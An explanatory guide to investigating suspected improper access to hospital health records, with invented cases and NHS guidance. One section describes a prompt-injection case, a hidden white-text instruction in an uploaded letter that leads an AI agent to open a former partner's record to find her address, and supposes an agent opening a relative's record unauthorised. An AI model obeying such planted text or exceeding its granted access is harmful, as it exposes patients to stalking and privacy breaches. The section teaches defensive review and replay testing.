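The reviewer next searches Costa's appointments, admissions, referrals and notes for a link to Reid. The best evidence is clinical work recorded at the time of the access. At Nottingham, the Caldicott Guardian cleared eight of the 50 people in the later audit because they had completed clinical actions in the system.

Reid did nothing of that kind. But she had nursed Costa three weeks earlier, when Costa spent two nights on Ward 9 with a broken wrist. That care had ended and there is no new task in the log, so the earlier stay is a weak reason to close the case.

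Reviewers can also make the opposite mistake and treat the lack of a link between employee and patient as proof of improper access. Bed managers, complaints staff and researchers open records of patients they never meet. Shehmar notes that the Nottingham trust had 589 research projects open to new participants on the day of the attack and recruited 56 people that day, so staff were screening patients for research. If an employee says they opened a record for research, a reviewer can check by asking for the project's name and its list of screened patients.

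### Checking the rota and the role

Reid was on a night shift, but being at work does not give anyone a reason to open a particular record. He would have had much more to explain if he had been on leave.

In the case that led to the wider Nottingham review, a doctor was spending a "taster day" in ophthalmology on the day of the attack. The log showed that the doctor accessed all three deceased victims' records six days later, during a night shift in acute medicine. The rota confirmed that the doctor was at work, but it did not explain why anyone on that shift would need the records of people who had died the week before. There can be good reasons to open a dead patient's record, such as a coroner's enquiry or a review of deaths, and these usually leave paperwork.

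The reviewer also compares what the employee opened with what the job requires. The system's permissions are a poor guide to what the job requires. *Curiosity is not an excuse* (Arnold, 2026), by the ICO's chief executive, distinguishes being able to view a record from having a legitimate need to view it. At Nottingham, receptionists at the main entrance had the same access as ward receptionists, who need more clinical detail. The trust has since limited the main-entrance receptionists to non-clinical information. A reviewer who finds excessive permissions should report them separately, because correcting them will not settle whether a particular access was proper.

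### Checking what was opened, and for how long

A nurse checking how a wrist was healing would open the latest X-ray report or the fracture clinic's letter. Reid instead opened a psychiatric letter and closed the record 84 seconds later.

Neither fact is conclusive. Reid may not have been reading all that time, and some systems open the newest document automatically, so the log could list a letter Reid never chose to open. The reviewer asks the hospital's EHR team, who confirm that letters open only when a user clicks on them. That makes an accident less likely, and the reviewer can now ask Reid specifically about the letter.

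### Asking the line manager

Managers know about work that no system records, such as a swapped shift or a doctor's spoken request. The reviewer should begin by asking Reid's manager a general question, whether Ward 9 nurses follow up patients after discharge, because a manager who hears at the start that Reid is in trouble may try to protect him or assume the worst. The manager answers that the fracture clinic does all the follow-up.

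A task list or a message from the time would settle the matter in Reid's favour, but a manager's statement that "he must have had a reason" would not be enough. The Nottingham group checked managers' conclusions against shift patterns and lists of the staff involved in the victims' care, and asked for more detail where an account was unclear.

Some staff have no manager to ask. The doctor at Nottingham was a temporary worker without a line manager at the trust, and in January 2025 the data protection office was still working out how anyone could investigate.

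### Hearing the employee

Nottingham's managers used a six-page form for these meetings. It covered what the employee understood about the rules, why they had opened the record, whether other staff were involved, what they did with the information, and whether anyone had spoken to them about improper access before.

Reid should see the log entries and have a chance to explain them before anyone suggests an answer. He says he wanted to know how Costa's wrist was healing and clicked on the letter at the top of the list.

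A specific reason that the reviewer can check may settle the case. Costa's permission would not settle it, because NHS England says staff must not use their work access to look up a friend's record at the friend's request, unless this is part of an authorised role and local process.

Delay makes a staff member's explanation harder to judge. The Nottingham meetings began 20 months after the attack. By then, an honest nurse could easily have forgotten one record among thousands, and someone with something to hide had had time to think of a reason. Sanjoy Kumar, whose daughter Grace O'Malley-Kumar was one of the three people killed, raised with the trust the risk that staff would justify their access after the fact. The best protection is to rely on evidence from the time of the access, such as a note, a message or a list of cases.

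### Follow-up, learning and clinical audit

Checking on a former patient is a grey area, and NHS England revised its guidance on this within weeks of publishing it in July 2026. Pye (2026) reported the update on 19 August in *Doctors given new guidance on how to lawfully access health records*. The table compares the July version, as summarised by Viggers (2026) in *New NHS guidance on unlawfully accessing patient records*, with the revised text as it stood in September.

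| Situation | July 2026 | Revised version |
|---|---|---|
| Curiosity | "Personal or professional curiosity" is never a legitimate excuse | "Personal curiosity" is never a legitimate excuse |
| Former patients | Unlawful without a valid reason | Still unlawful without one, but necessary follow-up and reflective practice count as valid reasons |
| Complaints and legal claims | Staff should not use the access they have for direct care | Lawful if staff follow local procedures |
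| Mistakes | Not unlawful, but staff should report them as soon as possible | Not unlawful; staff should stop reading, and report recurring system problems |

The words "professional curiosity" caused much of the difficulty. A surgeon who checks whether last month's operation worked is curious, but patients benefit when surgeons learn from their results. The British Medical Association, the doctors' trade union, asked for "important clarifications" about when doctors may look up a patient's information. In *NHS England's updated guidance on accessing patient records*, the Association of Anaesthetists complained that the earlier version appeared to rule out using records to follow a patient's progress, assure quality or plan later operations, and it welcomed the change.

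The revised guidance also accepts clinical audit, reviews of deaths and complications, and teaching as reasons for access. Access should always have a clear work purpose, be necessary for that purpose, use no more information than the purpose reasonably requires, match what the patient would expect, and follow the organisation's policies.

Reid's best defence is reflective practice, in which regulated professionals review their own work to improve it. The reviewer can test this by searching the log for Reid's access to the records of other patients he has nursed. If he regularly looks up X-ray reports a few weeks after discharge and keeps notes on what he learns, the explanation is credible. If Costa is the only patient he has followed up this way, the access looks like curiosity about a colleague. Even if he wanted to learn about her wrist, he would not need to read a psychiatric letter.

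Clinical audit is an easier reason for access to verify because an audit normally has a written question and a list of cases. An audit of wrist fractures would cover many patients, so a single access labelled "audit" needs more explanation. A national audit usually also needs specific legal approval if patients have not consented.

Access for teaching is still hard to judge. The barrister who checked Nottingham's cleared cases found one person who had opened a record for education, in good faith and for very limited purposes. The trust took no action but told the team that clinicians should not use records for education if they were not otherwise involved in the patient's care. NHS England's revised text similarly ties access for teaching to providing or supporting care in an authorised placement, training role or supervised activity. Even so, a working group at the trust concluded in 2026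 that staff needed clearer guidance. To be fair to staff, a reviewer should judge an old access by the rules they had at the time.

Privacy campaigners consider the revised list too generous. medConfidential's *NHS England makes another privacy mess (and will hide abuses from patients)* proposes asking whether the explanation would seem entirely reasonable to a patient who could see every access. The question is useful in Reid's case, because Reid's interest in the psychiatric letter would be hard to explain to Costa. It works less well for staff whose jobs patients rarely hear about. A patient may be surprised that a bed manager opened the record, even though the hospital could not have found a bed otherwise.

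### Deciding the case

The reviewer concludes that Reid's access was probably improper. He had no current task, his account does not explain the letter, and the log shows no habit of following up former patients. Whether he meant harm is a separate question that affects the penalty.

Some cases will stay unresolved. If Reid had opened only the X-ray report, and nobody could tell whether he was reflecting on his work or just curious, the accurate finding would be "unexplained". The hospital could remind him of the rules without treating him as guilty.

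Penalties should reflect the seriousness of the access. One example of a minor breach in Nottingham's investigation checklist is an employee looking at their own or a close relative's record to check an appointment. The response should be retraining, a conversation and a letter on file. Opening a colleague's psychiatric letter is more serious, because it exposes private information to someone Costa works with.

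Hospitals sometimes have to act before they reach a decision. In 2026 Sir Jim Mackey, the head of NHS England, announced that staff suspected of improper access would be suspended immediately and lose access to NHS computer systems, according to Formosa Deportiva. Hospitals therefore need to define "suspected". If appearing in the log were enough for suspicion, Nottingham would have suspended the 50 people it later cleared, many of whom had presumably treated the victims. It would be fairer to wait until the reviewer has finished the desk checks and found no work reason for the access, though evidence that someone was copying or selling data would justify acting sooner.

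### Recording the reasons

The file should contain the log entries, the sources the reviewer checked, Reid's explanation, the finding and the reasons for it. Cleared cases need the same documentation, because an employee or patient may challenge them later.

The families at Nottingham wanted every clearance checked. The trust first planned to check a random sample, but then appointed a barrister to examine every one. The barrister found the process careful and saw no basis for reopening any of the 50 cases.

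The families also wanted to see the reasons. The barrister's case-by-case findings were in confidential annexes, and the trust believed blacking out names would not make the staff anonymous. It later prepared a separate table showing each person's type of job and why they were cleared, and eventually added the dates and times of access. A reviewer can avoid this extra work by writing a summary for the patient while the case is fresh, such as "Ward nurse, on duty, gave medication at 14:10 and opened the chart to record it."

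### Telling the patient and the authorities

The hospital should tell Costa what Reid opened, when he opened it, and how the hospital has responded. She may have to work with him the next day, so the hospital should ask her what would help before he returns to the ward.

It may also have to notify the regulator or the affected patients. Article 33 of the GDPR gives organisations 72 hours after they learn of a personal data breach to report it to the regulator, unless the breach is unlikely to put anyone at risk. In the United States, 45 CFR 164.404 requires hospitals to tell affected patients without unreasonable delay, and within 60 days of discovering the breach. Hospitals therefore can't wait for a disciplinary hearing before giving notice.

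The Nottingham trust reported its concerns to the ICO on the day of the Caldicott Guardian's first check. It wrote to the bereaved families eight days later, after an anonymous email warned that a newspaper already knew. The UK GDPR covers only living people, so the ICO took no further action on the deceased victims' records. The trust still had to tell the families, because health organisations have a duty of candour, which requires them to be open when something goes wrong.

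Dozens of staff at University Hospitals of Liverpool Group looked at the records of victims of the 2024 Southport attack, in which three girls died and ten other people were injured. This became public in May 2026. medConfidential alleges that the trust concealed the accesses until journalists found the paperwork, after the public inquiry into the attack had closed.

### An AI agent opens records outside its list

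Reviewing a flagged access by an AI agent follows much the same order, but the reviewer has to find out why the agent acted as it did. Suppose Eva Novak, who coordinates a clinic for patients awaiting surgery, asks an agent to summarise the records of Thursday's 24 patients and draft a letter to each. The agent opens 26 records, and screening software flags the two whose patients are not on the clinic list.

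The EHR's own log confirms that the agent opened both records while working on Novak's request. One is an old duplicate record for a patient on the list, so the reviewer clears that access and asks the records department to merge the duplicate into the patient's main record. The other belongs to Julia Marsh, who has no operation planned.

The hospital suspends the agent's access while it investigates. It also saves the request, the clinic list, the software version and every document the agent read, since an update from the vendor could make the event impossible to reproduce. The reviewer then considers five possible causes:

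| Possible cause | Evidence that would point to it | Who answers for it |
|---|---|---|
| The request | Novak asked for Marsh's record, or worded the request so broadly that it covered Marsh | Novak, or whoever wrote the agent's standing instructions |
| The permissions | The agent's account could open every record in the hospital | The manager who approved the account |
| Planted instructions | A document told the agent to open Marsh's record | Whoever planted them, and the hospital and vendor if their defences were poor |
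| A fault | A search or connection returns the wrong patient under the same conditions | The vendor, or the hospital's IT team if it built that part |
| The model's own choice | The request, documents and search were all sound, but the model added a record | The vendor for how the model behaves, and the hospital for giving it this task |

Novak's request mentions only the Thursday clinic, and she has never heard of Marsh. The agent's explanation would be weak evidence, so the reviewer checks what the agent read just before it opened Marsh's record. It had read a letter uploaded by Peter Hale, a patient on the list and Marsh's former partner. The letter contains an instruction, in white text on the white page, for any AI preparing a summary to include Marsh's current address in its letter to Hale.

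This kind of attack is called prompt injection. A language model receives its user's request and the documents it reads as text, and it may follow a sentence in a document as though the user had written it. Finding such a sentence does not prove that it caused the access, so the hospital's IT team replays the task in a test system with fictitious patients:

| Replay | Runs | Off-list record opened | Attempts refused |
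|---|---|---|---|
| Everything as on the day | 20 | 17 | 0 |
| Hidden sentence removed from Hale's letter | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| Hidden sentence kept, agent limited to the clinic list | 20 | 0 | 16 |

Deleting one sentence stopped the behaviour, so the planted instruction was the cause. The last row shows that narrower permissions would have blocked the access, although the agent would still have tried. The manager who approved the account therefore shares responsibility.

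Rare behaviour needs more replays, because models can respond differently to the same input. If the agent had opened the record in only one run in 20, there would be a 36% chance that it wouldn't open the record in any of 20 runs without the sentence, even if removing the sentence made no difference. Bringing that chance below 5% would take 59 runs.

Suppose instead that the agent had opened the record of a listed patient's sister to look for a family history of bad reactions to anaesthetic. Nobody had asked for this, the search worked correctly, and no document suggested it. The reviewer would then attribute the access to the model's own choice. Because the reviewer reaches this finding by ruling out other causes, later evidence of one could overturn it. The access would be improper even if the medical reason was sensible, because nobody had authorised the agent to open relatives' records.

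In the Hale case, Novak did nothing wrong. NHS England tells staff that it is not unlawful if a system opens a record they did not intend to view, and asks them to report recurring problems to the IT team and the data protection officer. Hale may have committed a crime, so the hospital should consult its lawyers about going to the police. Whatever the cause, the hospital is responsible to Marsh for the access, because it decided to use the agent on patients' records. It can pursue the vendor under their contract.

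Before restoring the agent's access, the hospital limits its account to the patients on each task's list and searches older uploads for hidden text. It also has to decide how urgently to contact Marsh. Novak approves every letter before it goes out and had not yet sent Hale's, so he did not receive Marsh's address. If he had, the hospital would need to telephone Marsh the same day, because he could go to her home. Marsh would still want to know that he had tried to find her.

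## Choosing reviewers and the skills they need

The finding against Tom Reid drew on his manager's knowledge of the ward, the EHR team's knowledge of the log and the reviewer's knowledge of the rules. Any of them working alone could have got the case wrong. A hospital therefore has to decide whom to ask for facts and who makes the finding.

### What each candidate sees and misses

The table covers eight candidates. A system owner is the manager responsible for one computer system. A data protection officer is the person whose job under the GDPR is to monitor an organisation's compliance.

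| Candidate | Sees well | May miss | Interest in the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Privacy officer | Confidentiality rules and past cases from the whole hospital | Informal work, such as a swapped shift | Many findings can make the office's prevention work look poor |
| Line manager | Who was working, and on what | Habits that the whole team shares | Needs the employee for the next shift, or would like to be rid of them |
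| Security analyst | Borrowed logins, bulk copying | Whether opening one chart made clinical sense | A security failure may be the analyst's own |
| System owner | What each log event means, who has which permissions | Clinical reasons for access | Loose permissions may be the owner's doing |
| Clinician | Whether the records opened fit the task | Gaps in the log, the work of clerical staff | May excuse a colleague for something clinicians often do |
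| Data protection officer | The law, and whether the process was sound | Daily work on the wards | Cannot independently check cases they decided |
| AI tool's supplier | Model versions and internal steps that the hospital may not hold | Local staff, patients and rules | Reputation, contract and liability |
| Patient | Which staff they know privately, what care they received | Work done out of their sight | May already suspect a particular person |

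Most of these interests can affect a decision without anyone lying. For example, a manager who is short of night nurses will find a plausible excuse more convincing.

### Who notices and who decides

In July 2026, NHS England's *Stopping unlawful access to records guidance for IG professionals* left hospitals a wide choice of monitors, including team managers, system administrators, system owners, and security or information governance staff. It adds that staff who work closely with a team are often best placed to identify unusual activity. One person, such as the Caldicott Guardian or the chief information officer, should be responsible for audit standards. Once somebody suspects an improper access, NHS England divides the work as follows:

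| Who | Task |
|---|---|
| Board and executives | Make sure a process exists, and take a consistent position on penalties |
| Information governance staff and data protection officer | Advise on the law, support the assessment of whether the access was unlawful, handle notification |
| Technical teams | Supply the logs and explain them |
| Line managers | Manage the employee's conduct and lead the disciplinary process |
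| Human resources (HR) | Advise on discipline and on referrals to professional regulators |
| Lawyers | Advise on possible crimes and on going to the police |
| Caldicott Guardian and senior information risk officer | Oversee the whole |

Under this division, information governance staff "support the assessment" and managers lead the disciplinary process, but nobody is assigned the most important job, which is making the finding. Unless a hospital assigns that job to someone, the line manager will probably end up doing it, because the disciplinary process comes next. The guidance also makes nobody responsible for reviewing what a clinical AI tool opened.

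There is a good case for using reviewers who are close to the team. Eastern Eye's *NHS staff accessing patient records* reports 3,029 incidents over five years at 79 hospital and ambulance trusts, based on figures the Press Association obtained under freedom of information law. The East of England Ambulance Service accounted for 182 of them, and it said that many of the potential cases its audits identified later proved to have legitimate operational reasons. Someone who had worked in its control room would presumably have recognised some of those reasons at once.

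But closeness also distorts judgement, either for or against the employee. Reid's manager may have worked nights with him for years. Another manager might use an ambiguous log entry to get rid of a nurse who complains a lot. And if everyone on a ward looks up former patients, nobody there will find it unusual.

The hospital as a whole also has an interest in what reviewers find, because a hospital that looks harder will report more incidents. Milton Keynes University Hospital recorded 94 incidents and attributed them to strong monitoring. Of the 143 trusts that the Press Association approached, 64 gave no precise figure. A low number may therefore mean good behaviour, weak monitoring or reluctance to answer. The ICO's *UK health sector warned to tackle medical record snooping* (November 2026) announced a letter from the regulator to more than 200 health leaders, asking each for a personal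 assurance that their safeguards work. A chief executive who has given that assurance has more to lose if a reviewer then uncovers a serious failure.

Hospitals can get most of the benefit of local knowledge and keep reviews independent if people close to the team supply the facts and someone outside it makes the finding. The manager would answer a checkable question, such as whether Ward 9 nurses follow up patients after discharge, and the outside reviewer would decide whether Reid's access was acceptable.

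The data protection officer is better placed to check the reviewers than to be one. NHS England notes that the officer may need to see investigation files to judge whether the process is robust. An officer who had decided those cases would be judging their own decisions, and the UK GDPR bars the officer from other duties that create a conflict of interest.

### A hospital office and a provincial one

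UNC Health's central privacy office handles every alert, so people outside the employee's team review the finding. This works less well when the flagged employee is an executive the privacy office reports to. In those cases, a hospital needs a reviewer from outside.

Ontario Health, an agency that runs an EHR shared by health care providers across the Canadian province, splits the job between organisations. Under Ontario Health's *Electronic Health Record Privacy Auditing and Monitoring Policy* (2026), an alert goes through these steps:

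1. Software raises an alert when an access matches a preset threat scenario.
2. The chief privacy officer assigns a member of the privacy team to review it.
3. If the alert concerns a provider's employee, the privacy team does a first review and, where appropriate, passes the report to that provider.
4. The provider investigates its own employee and tells Ontario Health if it identifies a privacy incident.

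For other audits, technical staff extract the log entries and the privacy team reads them, so the people who run the database don't judge what is in it. Ontario Health also carries out random manual audits at least once a year. Whoever conducts the audit works with the relevant manager, and the chief privacy officer receives the results within two business days after the audit ends.

The first person to read an alert about a hospital nurse therefore works for someone other than the hospital, which makes the alert harder to suppress. Step 4 is the weak point because the policy requires a provider to report back only when it finds an incident. A provider that doesn't reply may have cleared the nurse or may never have looked. A short reply with reasons in every case would show which. Ontario Health also reviews alerts about its own staff, so it has the same conflict of interest there as any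 other employer.

A single hospital can manage with the simpler UNC arrangement. When many employers share one record, they need something like Ontario's, because no one office knows everybody's work. Liberal England's *Mental health patients are declining treatment* (2026) quotes Tim Clement-Jones, the Liberal Democrat spokesperson on digital matters in the House of Lords, on what happens without clear roles. When access to patients' records was questioned at a London mental health trust and at the London Care Record, neither could confirm that every access was legitimate. He understood that the regulator had to establish who was responsible for the data. NHS England advises organisations that share records to agree beforehand where the logs are, who may request them, and how they will investigate jointly.

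### Technical staff and suppliers as witnesses

System owners and database staff know the log better than anyone, but some of them may be able to read patient data without the log recording it. A health minister told Parliament in March 2026 that "all access is audited" in the NHS (Ahmed, 2026, *Medical Records*). Computer Weekly's *Child rapist could have profiled victims through unaudited access to NHS databases* reports a whistleblower's contrary claim that at many trusts, direct database queries leave little or no trace. The whistleblower said a typical hospital has up to 20 analysts who make such queries. The trust that had employed the analyst in the headline said it had found nothing to suggest that he committed his crimes as part of his job. NHS England replied that trusts must meet standards that include keeping audit logs.

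Even if a standard requires audit logs, they may not include analysts' queries. A hospital can check this in an afternoon by having an analyst query a fictitious patient's record and then looking for the query in the log. Whatever the result, someone outside the technical team should review that team's accesses.

The supplier of an AI tool similarly has both useful knowledge and a stake in the outcome. In the case of the letter with hidden text, the supplier might be the only party able to explain why the agent followed the instruction, but it would also have a reason to emphasise the hospital's loose permissions over its own weak defences. Its account is therefore useful but needs checking. The replay with fictitious patients is a good way to do this without exposing Julia Marsh's details to another company. All of this depends on the contract obliging the supplier to hand over prompts,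 tool calls and version histories on request.

### Skills for each task

A review needs several kinds of skill, and the invented cases show where each one matters.

| Task | Skill | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Judge whether the access fits the work | Knowledge of clinical and clerical work | A nurse checking a wrist needs the X-ray report, not a psychiatric letter |
| Establish what happened | Reading log data, including event names, duplicates and missing systems | "View Clinic Letter" means that the user clicked on it |
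| Hear the employee | Interviewing without suggesting answers | Reid gives his reason before anyone offers him one |
| Decide what follows | Employment law and hospital policy | Retraining for a minor breach, a hearing for a serious one |
| Find out what an AI tool was told | Reading prompts | Eva Novak's request covered only Thursday's clinic |
| Follow what the tool did | Reading tool calls | A search by name returned the radiographer's chart |
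| Find out what the tool could do | Reading permissions | The agent's account could open every record |

A reviewer has to read everything the model received, which may include standing instructions from the hospital or supplier and every document it opened, as well as what the user typed. A reviewer who read only Novak's request would have missed the sentence in white text, and might have concluded that the model opened Marsh's record without being told to.

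To check a tool call, the reviewer compares what the agent asked for with what came back. To check permissions, they compare the records the account could open with those the task needed.

A privacy officer could probably learn to read all three from worked examples in a few days, since none of them requires programming. Designing a replay like the one for Hale's letter is harder because it is a small experiment.

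Some of these skills are rarely found in the same person. Few people have both worked on a ward and queried a database, and employment law is a separate profession. The rarest combination is probably clinical knowledge and experience of reading an AI agent's log, because agents are new and few people have reviewed one.

The best recent evidence of a shortage comes from England. In *The difficult reality of inappropriate access to health and care records* (2026), Nicola Byrne, the National Data Guardian, who advises on the confidentiality of health data, drew on interviews and workshops with information governance staff and Caldicott Guardians. She explains that even organisations with screening software don't always have the capacity to check its alerts, which can take significant time and expertise. Her evidence is testimony from people who do the work and doesn't include a count of vacancies,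 but it is consistent with the small US privacy offices in SAI360's survey.

Byrne also heard that information governance and HR teams often have different priorities. In Reid's case, a privacy officer would want to tell Anna Costa soon, while an HR adviser might want to finish a fair hearing before anyone shares his name. The two departments should agree on the order of these steps before a case arises.

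Recent training has mostly been for staff who open records. In November 2026, NHS England's *NHS rolls out new staff training to crack down on snooping* announced new content for an online course that about 150,000 NHS staff use each month. The new content covers the penalties for improper access and how to report a colleague. Even basic training has been difficult to deliver to everyone. In 2021/22, 29% of NHS trusts missed the target of training and testing 95% of their staff, according to the National Data Guardian's annual report for 2023–24.

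If the course succeeds, reviewers will receive more reports, but the course won't teach them how to assess those reports. Mistakes in assessing them are also more serious now that NHS England expects trusts to suspend staff on suspicion of snooping. NHS England's *NHS staff suspected of snooping on patient records to be immediately suspended* also tells trusts to refer any registered professional they dismiss for snooping to the relevant regulator. A junior employee who misreads a log can now send an innocent nurse home for weeks. Hospitals therefore need their most experienced people, whom they often reserve for the final hearing, to do the first reading of the logs as well.

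### A team for a large hospital

A large hospital already employs most of the people it needs to cover these skills. Only the lead reviewer and the log analyst need to do this work as their main job.

| Member | Contribution | Steps aside when |
|---|---|---|
| Lead reviewer, in the privacy office | Makes the finding and writes down the reasons | The case concerns the privacy office or its superiors |
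| Log analyst | Extracts the entries and explains them | The case concerns technical staff |
| A nurse, a doctor and a bed manager, on call | Say whether the access fits the work | The case concerns their own team |
| HR adviser | Joins interviews and advises on penalties | The adviser has already supported the employee |
| AI specialist | Reads tool calls and runs replays | The specialist chose or configured the tool |

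The last column matters as much as the others. An AI specialist who set up the ward agent's search would be slow to suspect it. When the lead reviewer has to step aside, a privacy officer from another hospital can take the case, just as the barrister stepped in when the Nottingham families wanted the trust's clearances checked. The Caldicott Guardian hears the difficult cases, and the data protection officer checks a sample of the closed ones.

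The log analyst should report to the privacy office, at least for this work. An analyst whose career depends on the head of IT is in an awkward position when the evidence points to the IT department.

### A team for a small clinic

A clinic with 12 staff can't separate roles this way. Its manager knows every employee and many of the patients, and so is very good at noticing odd accesses. But those relationships also make it hard for the manager to judge the accesses impartially, especially in a small town, where the employee under suspicion may be a relative.

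The clinic needs one person from outside, who can be a privacy officer shared by several clinics. Each month the manager checks every access to the records of staff and their relatives, plus 20 accesses chosen at random. If there are ten accesses to staff and relatives' records and each check takes five minutes, the 30 checks take two and a half hours. If the manager can't explain an access from the appointment book or the patient's notes, it goes to the privacy officer, who decides whether it was appropriate.

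The officer also has to check the manager's own access to records, and should get that log directly from the EHR supplier, because a manager who prepares the report could leave entries out. People at neighbouring clinics that share an officer may also have friends and relatives in common, so it helps if the officer lives some distance away.

A clinic of this size will not employ an AI specialist. It can manage without one by using only clinical AI tools whose logs name the user, the tool and the request, and by agreeing in advance who will help with a replay. If nobody can explain why a tool opened a record, the clinic should switch the tool off until somebody can.

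### Patients as readers of the log

Patients could also read the log of their own records. The privacy campaign group medConfidential wants NHS England to show patients every access to their records in the NHS App. It argues that hospitals and national bodies each have incomplete information, while the patient is the only person present at every appointment. Snooping staff exploit these gaps in information. Visible logs would also deter them, since few people would open a neighbour's record if they knew the neighbour could find out.

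The deterrence argument is plausible, and deterrence does not require a reviewer. The claim about knowledge is partly right, but medConfidential's *carry on Creeping, by NHS England* goes too far in calling patients the only people who will know for sure that an access is inappropriate. Even at Nottingham, about half of the staff who had opened the deceased victims' records had a work reason. A patient reading a similar log would find dozens of strangers in it, many of whom had good reasons to open the record.

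Patients know things that no hospital database contains, such as that the clerk in radiology is a former partner or that a nurse is feuding with their sister. A rule that matches surnames misses accesses by these people. Hospitals already depend on what patients know when patients complain. In a survey the Minnesota Department of Health published in 2014, 87% of hospitals and clinics checked for improper access in response to complaints, and 54% acted on flags from the EHR.

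Some patients can't read the log because they are dead, unconscious or very ill, and victims of notorious crimes are often among them. Letting patients see the log also creates risks. A parent or partner who manages someone's account might learn from it that a sexual health clinic had opened the record, and a violent patient would learn the names of staff.

The official objection to informing patients has been complexity. According to the National Data Guardian's annual report, the Guardian's panel discussed the idea in July 2023 with the team behind GP Connect, which shares family doctors' records with other organisations. The panel generally supported it, and suggested public engagement and a pilot first. Later talks with the team established that it would be technically and legally complex for NHS England, but the report does not explain what the difficulties were. medConfidential says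 the Department of Health decided against informing patients in 2024 because it would be too complex "technically and legally", and recorded this in the annual report, but the report records no decision by the Department.

The technical part of the objection is getting weaker. NHS England's *Patient Audit Record Service (PARS)* describes a central store for audit logs, built on the FHIR AuditEvent format and now in limited testing. The organisation that requests the evidence decides whether an access was proper. The PARS plan lists showing logs in the NHS App under "Later", as something to explore, with no date. In a letter that Clement-Jones read out in the Lords, a minister wrote only that the government is "looking into" how patients could better monitor who has opened their records, possibly through the app.

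Other countries have gone further. Estonia's national health portal already lets patients see who has viewed their data. Article 9 of the European Health Data Space regulation, which does not cover England, will give patients throughout the EU a right to learn who opened their data, when, and which parts. The right applies from 26 March 2029 to patient summaries and electronic prescriptions, and from 26 March 2031 to test results, medical images and discharge reports.

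Campaigners also want patients to be told the reason for an access, which Article 9 does not require. An amendment in medConfidential's *Health Bill* (2026) would entitle patients to understand "who, when, where, what and why". The first four are usually in the log or easy to add. Audit logs lack the reason, so someone would have to type it in or software would have to infer it from appointments and orders.

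Duffy (2013), in *Facilitating Patient and Administrator Analyses of Electronic Health Record Accesses*, built software of the second kind in response to US plans to give patients reports on who had opened their records. Duffy expected these reports to contain so much information that they might confuse people. The software colours each entry by its level of alert and adds a description. One component explains the user's job, another draws on clinical notes and orders, and a third looks for unusual behaviour. Duffy tried it on several months of log data from Northwestern Memorial Hospital and showed that software can annotate a real log for patients. Because identities had been removed from the data, the trial couldn't test whether the patients concerned would have understood the annotations or spotted an access they knew to be wrong.

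A hospital could test this by showing a few dozen volunteers their own logs, asking which entries they would question, and then investigating those entries. The wording will matter a great deal, because most patients won't understand "LUNDM, View Chart Summary", and it would be misleading if an AI agent had opened the record. "Software preparing Dr Lund's ward round opened a summary of your chart" is longer but accurate.

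Poor wording would also take up reviewers' time. If 100,000 patients can see their logs and 1% of them query one entry, reviewers receive 1,000 queries. At 20 minutes each, answering them takes 333 hours, or more than two months' work for one person. If each query costs $20 to answer and catching an improper access is worth $2,000, the work would be worthwhile if more than one query in 100 revealed improper access. The rate may well be higher than that among patients who recognise a name, but it will be lower among those who are puzzled by a job title.

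## How reviewers go wrong and how to test them

A well-chosen reviewer can still clear someone who snooped or accuse an innocent nurse. The best experiments on why people make such mistakes tested radiologists, other doctors and volunteers, not privacy reviewers. A hospital can learn from them which mistakes to look for, but it has to measure how often its own reviewers make them.

### Missing what is rare

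People miss a larger share of what they are checking for when it is rare. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to an urban hospital's normal workload over nine months, so cancer stayed rare in the radiologists' daily work. The radiologists missed 30% of these cancers. Six radiologists later read the same 100 cases in a session where half the patients had cancer, and missed 12%.

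The effect may be smaller in a privacy office, because reviewers there collect evidence from rotas and appointment lists, whereas reading a mammogram is a visual search. But the conditions are similar, since reviewers in the illustrative month clear more than 60 proper accesses for every improper one. If they missed 30% of the 80 improper accesses among their flags, they would find 56. Because the software flags only 80% of the hospital's improper accesses, the software and reviewers together would catch 56% of them.

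*Low Target Prevalence Is a Stubborn Source of Errors in Visual Search Tasks* (Wolfe, Horowitz and colleagues, 2007) tested remedies on volunteers searching images. Several failed, but a short burst of practice with many targets and immediate feedback kept the volunteers alert through a later stretch with few targets and no feedback. A privacy office could copy this by starting each week with ten closed cases, half of them improper, and giving reviewers the answer after each one. The volunteers had missed rare targets because they became readier to answer "nothing there", not because their eyesight got worse. Practice that reverses this tendency will probably also make reviewers question more innocent staff, so the office should count false alarms as well as misses.

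### Accepting the software's suggestion

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion without checking it enough. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2025) measured it in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, a randomised trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan. Each doctor worked through six written cases with advice from ChatGPT. For half the doctors, the researchers planted errors in the advice on three cases. These doctors scored 73.3% on diagnostic reasoning, while those with unaltered advice scored 84.9%. All of them had taken a 20-hour course on AI that covered checking its output, so training alone is a weak defence.

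Experience helps more, though not enough. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023), 27 radiologists rated mammograms alongside suggestions they believed came from AI. When the suggestion was right, radiologists at every level of experience rated about 80% of the images correctly. When it was wrong, the least experienced got 20% right and the most experienced got 45%.

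In a privacy office, the bias can make a reviewer too suspicious or too trusting. A reviewer who sees a suspicion score of 0.97 beside Tom Reid's name may read his explanation as an excuse. The same reviewer may skip the psychiatric letter if they see a label such as "probably appropriate".

The simplest remedy is to have reviewers write down a provisional finding before they see the score. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested designs of this kind in *To Trust or to Think*, with 199 people making decisions about food. People overrelied on the AI less when the design made them think before accepting its advice than when it just showed them the advice and an explanation. They liked the most effective designs least, so a privacy office should expect complaints. The office should also shuffle each day's cases, because reviewers who know the list is sorted from most to least suspicious can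 guess a case's score from its position.

### Tiring of false alarms

Hospitals already know this problem from the alerts EHRs show doctors. In *Effects of Workload, Work Complexity, and Repeated Alerts on Alert Fatigue*, Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017) studied three and a half years of alerts to 112 primary care clinicians. The likelihood that a clinician accepted a reminder fell by 30% with each additional reminder in the same appointment. It also fell by 10% for every five-percentage-point rise in the share of reminders that repeated an earlier one for the same patient.

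Clinicians' trouble with reminders came from clutter and repetition. The number of patients they saw made no clear difference, and they did not gradually lose interest in newly introduced reminders. If the same is true of reviewers, removing repeated flags will help more than hiring a second reviewer. A nurse who treats a neighbour every week for a year might set off the same address rule 50 times. The software can merge those flags into one case, provided it opens a new case when the nurse looks at something different, such as psychiatric notes.

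The evidence is indirect. Ancker and colleagues counted how often clinicians accepted reminders, and ignoring a reminder is sometimes the right decision.

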